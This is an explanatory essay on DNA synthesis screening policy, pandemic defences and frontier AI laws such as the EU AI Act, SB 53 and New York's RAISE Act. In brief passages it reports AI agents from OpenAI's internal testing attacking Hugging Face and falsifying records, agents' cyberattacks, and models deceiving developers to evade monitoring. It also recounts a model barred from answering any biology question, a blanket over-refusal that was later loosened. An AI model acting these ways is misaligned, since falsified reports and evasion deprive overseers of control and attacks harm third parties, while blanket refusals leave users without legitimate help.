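The funding condition was introduced in 2024 as part of President Biden's executive order on AI. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers who declared that they screened orders. But President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and on 5 May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework, which took them eighteen months.

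The new policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, is considerably stronger than the 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers will have to use screening systems tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

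Like the NIH guidelines, it applies only to people who take federal money. They make up much of the market, since *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. But a later president could withdraw it as easily as Trump withdrew the last one.

### Why screening stayed voluntary

In 2006, scientists disagreed about how to define a dangerous sequence, and in 2010 a National Academies study concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. This uncertainty was a good reason not to make companies look for unknown dangers, but it should not have stopped governments from requiring checks against pathogens that the law already controlled. The leading companies were already making those checks.

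The government could have attached conditions to its grants without a new law, so congressional gridlock does not explain the delay either. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, pointed out in a 2015 study that such a condition would give companies a strong incentive to follow the guidance. It also found that most already did, which probably made the problem look solved.

The main thing missing was political priority. Nobody is known to have started an outbreak with DNA bought from a company, so officials who did nothing faced no consequences. State governments mostly left the matter to the federal government, which had not regulated it. Maryland's legislators withdrew a screening bill in 2021 after the state's technology trade group argued that the matter needed federal regulation.

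Companies that screened DNA orders carefully had a commercial reason, as well as a public-spirited one, to want a law requiring screening. As DNA got cheaper, paying experts to investigate suspicious orders took up a growing share of the cost. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips screening may win the order.

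Politicians became interested in screening because of AI. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, use Kingdon's three streams to explain the change, and count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 against 18 since 2022. Their count includes letters, as well as bills that never passed, so it measures attention better than results. But their explanation fits, because specialists had kept a solution ready for years and fear of AI gave them a problem that politicians wanted to solve. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

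The other missing part was a way to check the screening systems themselves. Under the Biden order, NIST was to write specifications and the Department of Homeland Security was to design tests of the systems, but neither had finished when Trump revoked the order. NIST now has an even bigger job and no guaranteed funding for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, from an article in *Science*, as welcoming the move from voluntary to verified screening but worrying about how much NIST must do in a short time. If NIST falls behind, the policy could revert to the honour system it replaced.

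Legislatures could now settle most of the remaining questions. The table compares the main measures.

| Place | Measure | Who must screen or buy from screeners | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Every supplier to American customers | Senate bill, introduced in January 2026 |
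| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public ones | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

The European proposal has the heaviest penalties, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. The American bill has support from both parties and, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, would add audits and realistic tests of whether screening works. But it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

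Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases, and think that a US screening rule for everyone who sells there might cover about half of the world's orders. But about 34 per cent of suppliers are in China, which has no national screening rule, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes adding the subject to the two governments' AI talks. Several of the largest Chinese suppliers already say that they follow the industry's screening protocol. Screening is a more promising subject for agreement than slowing AI, because the burden falls on DNA suppliers and neither government would give up much.

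The long delay in requiring screening may have done some harm after all. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who fund and promote screening, concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical progress could make it less robust than they had hoped, and that they might one day give it lower priority. They still think better methods can keep up. If they are wrong, governments will have made screening compulsory only towards the end of its most useful years.

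### Can AI help a novice?

Much of the recent alarm rests on the idea that AI will let untrained people make biological weapons. The best direct test so far is a randomized trial that Shen Zhou Hong and co-authors published in 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that stand in for producing a virus. One group could use the internet and leading AI models, while the other could use only the internet.

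In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI could therefore have hindered novices slightly or helped them considerably.

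The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It cannot rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished that a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone undetected. It provides no evidence on how much AI helps someone who already has training.

The models dated from mid-2025. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding people back (Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*). This makes the result less reassuring than it first looks, because developers can fix bad advice more easily than they can make up for users' lack of skill. Newer models have done better on every biology benchmark, including tests of laboratory troubleshooting, according to oliviahelens,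 a blogger who works on biosecurity at the Institute for Progress. Officials badly need a comparable trial of 2026 models, but nobody appears to have published one.

Companies have had to decide without it. When Anthropic released its Fable model in 2026, it was worried enough to stop the model from answering any biology question. It has since built better filters, which oliviahelens reports have cut refusals by about 85 per cent. Like NIH in 1978, Anthropic started with a crude restriction and loosened it once it had a more precise one. Students and researchers lost a useful tool in the meantime, but a company can reverse such a decision in weeks.

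The case for screening DNA orders depends much less on the trial, because a supplier should refuse to send a dangerous sequence to a stranger whether or not the stranger had help from AI.

### Defences against any pathogen

Some defences work even when nobody knows which pathogen is coming, or whether it will come from nature, an accident or an attack. They are therefore worth putting in place under most accounts of how the risk will develop.

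oliviahelens argues that they are also urgent. Attackers are held back mainly by what they do not know, while defenders are held back by factories, buildings and supplies, so AI that supplies knowledge should help attackers sooner. The novice trial suggests that this had not happened by mid-2025, but a government that waits for a trial to show a large effect may start building too late.

Protective equipment is the most ready of these defences. A well-fitted respirator filters out most airborne particles whatever germ they carry, and reusable models can last through a long outbreak. The technology is old and an agency already exists to stockpile the equipment, but the United States still ran short. It handed out about 85 million disposable respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million,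 though officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. Everyone involved understood the problem, but Congress had little reason to pay for masks that might sit in a warehouse until they expired. The Institute for Progress wants steady funding for the stockpile and for factories that can expand production quickly.

Measures to clean indoor air are less ready. Ventilation and filters remove germs from a room, and certain ultraviolet lamps can kill them in the air. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but it is binding only if a government or a building's owner adopts it. Owners would pay for the equipment, while much of the benefit would go to tenants and the people they would otherwise infect.

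The evidence from real buildings is also thin. A randomized trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant effect on its main measure of infections, though another analysis of the data suggested a modest reduction. The Institute for Progress proposes large trials of several methods, followed by incentives for buildings that install the ones that work. That order seems right, and the trials would be worth paying for even if no engineered pandemic ever came, because cleaner air might also prevent colds and flu.

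Early detection depends on reading the genetic material in samples from travellers, hospital patients and sewage. Most medical tests look for a pathogen that doctors already suspect, but metagenomic sequencing reads whatever is in the sample, so it can detect a new one. The Institute for Progress proposes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spend $80 million a year on adding this sequencing to existing surveillance.

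That cost is small compared with the possible loss. Cutler and Summers estimated the cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that costly struck once a century, the average loss would be $160 billion a year, and the programme would pay for itself by preventing 1/2,000 of that. But it could prevent losses only if somebody acted on its warning. In 2020 the United States was still short of working tests weeks after Chinese scientists had published the new coronavirus's genome.

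## Long-term AI governance: what is ready and what is not

Rules for AI may go out of date faster than equipment such as respirators, since an old respirator still works against a new virus. The European Commission proposed an AI law in 2021, and California's legislature passed its first bill on frontier AI in 2024, so we can now check how well early rules fitted later models.

### The EU AI Act

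The Commission's original proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It had no rules for a single model that could do all of these. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted these rules until shortly before the final deal in December 2023.

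The added rules depend on how much computing power a developer used in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, explains that above 10^23 calculations a developer mainly has to document the model and have a copyright policy. The duties to test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents start at 10^25. Legislators worded these duties broadly and left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused.

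Anton Leicht thinks lawmakers kept writing the law for technology that had already changed. They focused first on particular uses of AI and then on training. Developers then found ways to improve models after training and began updating them often, which also made checks before a single release awkward. He sees the Code as a further attempt to adjust.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin that month too. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

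People who think early laws misfire can cite all of this, but so can people who think legislators can correct them. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and it can also put a smaller model in the top tier through its AI Office. The threshold has also held up better than Leicht's account suggests, because the best models still need a great deal of training. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed about eighteen models above 10^25 calculations.

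The EU postponed the oldest part of its AI Act, which covers uses such as sorting job applicants, because nobody had finished the standards. The speed of AI does not explain the delay, since software for sorting applicants raises much the same problems in 2026 as it did in 2021. The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added in a hurry, began on time, partly because a voluntary code could stand in for standards. The EU had to pass another law to postpone the older rules, and companies that had prepared for the original dates had spent some of their money too soon.

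### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 went further than anything Europe seriously considered. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. Experts told CSIS that even keen European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, one of his reasons was that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. According to the R Street Institute, he also objected that the bill applied the same requirements whether or not anyone used a system in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a reason to cover more models, while the second is a reason to regulate uses, as the EU had done at first.

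California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It follows the advice of experts he convened after the veto. The law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply only if the company also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. It sets no safety standards, but developers must explain whether and how they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A state department recommends changes to the thresholds each year, but only the legislature can make them.

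Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies SB 53 covers, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used to train their models. CSIS found three models above 10^26 calculations in Epoch AI's estimates, all from xAI and OpenAI, and concluded that in practice the law would apply only to those two companies. But Anthropic has written a safety framework to comply with SB 53, so CSIS's list is probably incomplete. Officials could demand companies' computing records, but voters and journalists have to rely on what the companies tell them.

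### What DeepSeek's figure left out

DeepSeek released its cheap model, R1, four months after the veto of SB 1047, and it roughly matched a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in December. Many people concluded from R1's reported training cost, about $5.6 million, that the bill's threshold was obsolete.

That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1. The company multiplied 2.8 million hours of chip time by a rental price of $2 an hour, and said plainly that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of acquiring its chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at about $294,000. CSIS thinks the full cost was much higher, and it is surely right.

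SB 1047's cost threshold would still have missed V3 if DeepSeek had reported the missing costs, because most of them would not have counted. The bill counted the computing power used to train a model, priced at market rates, and V3 cost about one-eighteenth of the threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, which is a thirtieth of SB 1047's limit and a third of the EU's.

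A cost threshold like the one in SB 1047 can still find the companies that reach new abilities first, because they went on spending far more than DeepSeek, so it is too strong to call it obsolete. The bill's supporters wanted to cover models more powerful than any then on sale, and DeepSeek's R1 only caught up with an existing one. But the threshold misses a rival that reaches the same ability a few months later for a fraction of the price. The bill always had this gap, and it matters most if the rival publishes its model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did.

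Legislators have tried to close the gap. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models that cost at least $5 million and were made by distillation, or training on a larger model's output. CSIS points out that this provision would have missed models made by any other cheap method, and New York dropped it. A bill in Michigan would cover developers that spent over $5 million on a model and over $100 million on all their models in the past year. The $100 million total would include some of the experiments that DeepSeek's figure left out.

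### New York and Illinois

Amendments weakened New York's RAISE Act before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Transformer, *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that cut these fines to $1 million and $3 million, removed the ban on risky releases and the protections for whistleblowers, and brought the act closer to California's SB 53. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the remaining differences.

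New York has created more institutions to oversee AI than its law might suggest. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state office to oversee large AI developers, which must register by 1 January 2027, and a research centre with $55 million to evaluate their models and help review their safety frameworks.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles SB 53 but requires outside audits. According to Tam's *United States*, the audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

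| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 calculations, or that the AI Office designates | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | In the Code, with exceptions | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million | 72 hours | Compulsory | Vetoed |
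| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Optional | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE | As SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Optional | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Compulsory from 2028 | January 2027 |

These three laws overlap so much that a company could mostly satisfy them all by following the strictest, though technology companies often complain about a patchwork of state laws. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar point about RAISE, which it contrasts with the more varied state laws on discrimination and child safety.

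No further state or federal law on frontier AI safety appears to have passed between early October and early December 2026. On 28 October, New York enacted a law on how chatbots treat children, but this is a present harm and a separate subject (Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026)). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act came from a wider package that would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build models (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that her Republican partner has not yet agreed.

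### Rules for companies or for models

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 that a law might apply to any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This test would not depend on how a company trains any particular model, so it should stay useful longer than a threshold based on computing power. It would also cover what a company does with its models before releasing them.

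The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for the last point, because it came out of OpenAI's internal testing. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have helped.

American legislators have partly adopted the idea, but they often measure revenue, which is a poor substitute for spending. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, run by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Observers believe it trains large models, but it sells nothing, so most of SB 53 would not apply to it. The strictest tier of the FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, because it covers only companies that have spent $10 billion on AI in three years and also earn over $5 billion a year.

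Rules for companies would do less about DeepSeek's successors, because a small firm can build a dangerous model cheaply, and the developer's internal procedures no longer matter much once other people have downloaded it. Legislators could combine rules for companies with rules for models. They could impose duties about security, internal use and incidents on any company that spends heavily, and let an agency add individual models that look dangerous, as the EU's AI Office can. California considered something like this for SB 53, but the attorney general would have needed a new law before adding a smaller developer, and the legislature dropped the provision.

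### Transparency duties

Transparency duties are the most ready of the measures that governments are considering. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish at least a version of the framework. Companies already have most of this information written down. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 turns practices that large companies already claim to follow into legal duties.

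Making such practices compulsory has a limited effect. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, for example, but it now requires a company that weakens its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Few people argue that it is too early for these duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right way to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Critics mostly complain that such transparency does too little. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that companies have to disclose only what they intend to do, not show that it works. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns about the summaries of internal risk assessments that large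 developers must file every quarter, even when nothing has changed. The few that matter could be missed unless the state analyses them all properly.

Both criticisms are about whether anyone competent reads and checks the documents. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects government bodies to verify companies' claims and thinks California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. The Trump administration objects for a different reason. It wants one light-touch national law, and in December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

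### Incident reporting

Governments also have systems for handling incident reports. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which can share them with legislators and the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the public cannot demand to see them, which should make companies more candid.

The weak part of SB 53 is its definition of an incident, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already begun. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. The July attack was the clearest warning of the year. It injured nobody, but some of the agents falsified records, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it. To give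 early warning, the law needs a definition that clearly covers such attacks.

Most of the public argument has been about reporting deadlines. If the clock had started on the day OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July and SB 53's 15-day rule by 4 August. That twelve-day difference could matter in a worse attack, but in this case the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened.

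Aviation has a better model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, with some protection from punishment, so investigators learn about dangerous situations that ended well. A similar system for AI would need a broader definition of a reportable incident and probably gentler penalties. California may soon broaden its definition. The state's November recommendations would cover more incidents and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Lawsuits may uncover facts too, but they give companies a reason to admit as little as possible.

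### Independent audits

"Audit" can mean two jobs. The first is checking whether a company follows its own safety framework, which resembles ordinary auditing. A competent outsider with access to the records could do it now, and Illinois has given firms until 2028 to get ready. The second is judging whether the framework is good enough, which depends on a science of testing that does not yet exist. An auditor making that judgment would face the same uncertainty as Anthropic, with less inside knowledge.

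The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly audit of compliance, and the very largest would also need a licensed organization to decide whether their frameworks keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. OpenAI supports this harder requirement, though not the whole bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The pseudonymous writer amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, objects that if only a handful of firms qualify as assessors, a long queue could have the same effect as a ban. The bill's drafters evidently saw this problem, because the bill would have a federal watchdog study the supply of assessors every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models.

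Legislators have repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills. According to CSIS, New York dropped them from RAISE, and California added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. But by September 2026, Newsom had signed laws to register AI auditors and set standards for organizations that verify safety. An audit requirement that takes effect in a few years can also help create the auditors it needs, much as American exhaust limits led carmakers to fit catalytic converters.

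Auditors' independence may be a harder problem than their number. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because they want the companies to keep working with them. California's report suggests that the state could choose who audits whom. Good evidence for this comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some auditors were assigned to factories at random, drew their pay from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported much more truthfully than those hired by the factories, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

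### Licensing and emergency shutdown

A licensing system would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. OpenAI publicly supported one in 2023. Officials would have to judge in advance whether a model was safe, but no test yet lets them do this, and no American agency has the legal power or enough staff to run such a system. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that requiring developers to prove safety first would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Blocking it would be the goal for some supporters of licensing, but not for most legislators.

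Dario Amodei and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would reply that a government can refuse permission to an obviously dangerous model without being able to certify that other models are safe. This power to refuse is weaker than full licensing and closer to ready. An emergency shutdown power requires even less knowledge, because officials would only have to recognize that a particular model was dangerous now.

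California's proposals show how such a power might work. State officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Developers would also have to show beforehand that they could shut their models down. It would be wise for them to practise, since complying with an order might mean quickly stopping 1,200 agents. Even if a developer complied fully, the order would not stop copies that people had already downloaded.

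Political support for an AI "kill switch" changed quickly. A CSIS analysis that ran to June 2026 concluded that the idea had lost support, since none of the newer state bills included it. But in July members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (Benedetto and Lewis, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft rules that would revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the shutdown power (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He is expected to run for president, which may have influenced his decision. His recommendations have no legal force, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

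The same recommendations include a power to limit recursive self-improvement (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). This is much less ready than a shutdown power, because there is no agreed way to measure the point at which using AI to build AI becomes dangerous. California also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. It would make sense to collect those figures for a while before choosing a limit.

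### An international agreement to limit development

An agreement between countries to limit AI development is the least ready of these measures. Governments have not settled what they would limit. Training is easiest to measure, but a cap on it would miss improvements made afterwards, as the EU's threshold does. No international body is responsible for checking compliance. Winter and Bullock, who oppose a treaty banning frontier development, thought in April 2026 that it had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon. Little has happened since to prove them wrong, although many more people in the industry now want to be able to slow down.

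Promises without checks have a poor record. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. One group that tracks compliance gave Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading companies a C or worse.

Inspectors could in principle verify an agreement on advanced AI by counting chips, as they count nuclear material, because advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. But the United States has had trouble keeping track of chips that American companies sold. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was smuggling Nvidia chips before the department restricted exports to it on 23 November 2026. A week earlier, the department had acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A treaty would have to cover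 rented chips too, and China would have to let foreigners check its data centres.

Some of this work is useful whether or not governments ever want a treaty. To satisfy export controls, Nvidia has announced that it will make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. If the method proves reliable, inspectors could later use it to check compliance with a limit on AI development.

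## Building expertise and institutions before they are needed

Someone in government will have to judge whether Nvidia's location checks can be fooled, and that skill takes years to develop. It is far from certain that governments will have competent staff when they need them, because they find such people hard to recruit and have sometimes let them go soon after hiring them. Yet those who want to wait, those who want to act and those who want to prepare all assume that these staff will be available.

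### Flynn's advice

In September 2017, many talented people were asking Carrick Flynn how to help with AI policy. Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had to tell most of them that there was little for them to do yet. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) argued that the field's basic questions were too tangled for ordinary research. For example, nobody knew whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He had even heard minimally plausible arguments that openness might make AI more dangerous and that invasive surveillance might make it safer.

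He thought most work on policy was "necessarily on hold" until a few people with an unusual talent for what he called "disentanglement research" had turned these questions into ones that others could study. He worried, as Dean Ball later did, that early laws would be hard to undo. He thought people could safely make only three or four recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, pay for joint international research.

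Flynn expected that once researchers had clearer answers, there might be only a short time to use them. He therefore advised others to gain skills and look for influential jobs, especially in the US federal government.

One reader agreed with most of this but objected to waiting. The reader thought many of these problems would never have confident answers, and that delay would leave policy to people who cared less about getting it right. Those people would also build reputations that gave them more influence later. China had already published a national AI strategy that summer.

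The post is now headed "No longer endorsed". Flynn's advice about jobs has held up better than his advice about timing. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, politicians suddenly wanted help with AI, and they turned to people who already had some standing. But the whole strategic picture is still not clear. Researchers still disagree about national laboratories and strict liability, and governments have passed AI laws anyway.

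### What career advisers recommend now

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, now thinks people who can carry out ideas are scarcer than the ideas themselves. Its *AI policy in the US government* says that implementation is often the bigger bottleneck, citing the opioid epidemic. Congress had public support and passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they mostly dealt with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising until 2022 because the main cause had shifted to illegally made fentanyl, and the laws had not kept up.

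The charity still tells most young people to start broadly. Its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, points out that an intern in Congress will spend much of the time answering phones, but will also learn how Congress works and meet people who may matter later. The guide makes an exception for anyone who expects the most important decisions within three to five years, who should probably concentrate on AI sooner. This exception is sensible, because someone on a ten-year path to becoming a senior official would have little influence over the main laws if they passed in the third year.

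Unlike Flynn in 2017, the charity 80,000 Hours thinks people can be useful before they know the right policy. Federal employees it interviewed for *Working in US AI policy* (2019) said they had more often done good by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by making remarkable things happen. An official does not need a theory of how humanity should handle superintelligence to recognize that a draft rule will not work.

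Knowledgeable officials can also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that they might tie AI safety to one political party, or reassure the public that someone is managing a risk when nobody is.

### Skills from other fields

Much of the expertise that AI policy needs comes from older fields, most clearly computer hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was nearly the same chip with a slower connection, and officials took a year to close the gap. Someone who understood how AI developers link chips together could have predicted this workaround.

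The government did have some people with the right background. Saif Khan had studied the chip-making supply chain at a Georgetown University research centre before working on semiconductor policy at the National Security Council. His research identified where a few companies in friendly countries controlled machines that China could not easily replace. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces export controls, needs this kind of knowledge every time a manufacturer changes a design.

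In 1976, an international group of scientists began working out how a network of seismic stations could tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake. The group ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, though governments mostly had no test ban to verify at the time. When governments opened a test ban treaty for signature in 1996, they could base its monitoring system on a network that scientists had already tried out. The treaty has still not entered into force, but the stations have detected every North Korean nuclear test. People who want countries to be able to verify limits on AI could start similar trials with data centres now.

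Information security specialists know how thieves break into networks, so they can help companies protect their models and help governments test what those models can do. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a think tank, listed 38 ways someone could steal an AI model, including bribing employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. Few were specific to AI. Public health officials know how to get doctors to report strange cases, investigate them quickly and decide what to tell the public before the facts are clear. An agency that collected reports of AI incidents would do much the same work.

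People who have regulated nuclear plants, chemical works or oil rigs can bring experience with the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular facility is safe to operate. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The method at least makes a company write down its assumptions, even where the science cannot yet support a firm conclusion. People who have worked in a legislature know which committee can block a bill and how a judge will read a clause that seems clear to an engineer.

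People from each of these fields also bring habits that may not suit AI. Arms inspectors are used to counting missiles, but counting is less reliable for AI models because a thief can copy one onto a few hard drives. Aviation regulators learn from thousands of flights by the same type of aircraft, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. The best recruits are probably people who know one of these fields well and have spent enough time with AI to notice where it differs.

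### Fellowships and their funders

Specialists who want to work in government often have no obvious way in. Fellowships are meant to provide one by paying people with technical training to spend a year or two in a congressional office or an agency. The American Association for the Advancement of Science started a fellowship programme in 1973 with seven scientists in Congress, and several thousand people have since taken part. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service run newer programmes for people who understand technology. 80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways into policy.

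The evidence that fellowships build expertise in government is weaker than the enthusiasm for them suggests. Programmes mostly publish stories about successful alumni and figures on how many stayed in public service. But fellows are ambitious and were chosen from many applicants, so many would have entered government anyway. A better study would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Fellowships still seem likely to be useful, because they can give a congressional office with no AI specialist one for a year at almost no cost.

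The low cost to the office also worries critics. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in important Senate offices and federal agencies through Horizon. The critics it quoted thought the fellows would steer Congress to focus on remote catastrophes and licensing rules. They also thought licensing would benefit leading companies such as Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Horizon denied that it promoted any particular policy.

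A funder can influence government offices without giving fellows instructions. If it supports a programme that attracts people who already share its concerns, the offices that receive them will hear more about those concerns than about others. The same foundation has also been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which recommends the fellowships, so people who praise this route into government are often not independent of its funders.

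Money does not always buy influence, however. When Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, a group funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, but he lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin. Voters could see the advertisements and read about who had paid for them. They will rarely know who pays a Senate office adviser's salary, so offices should disclose it.

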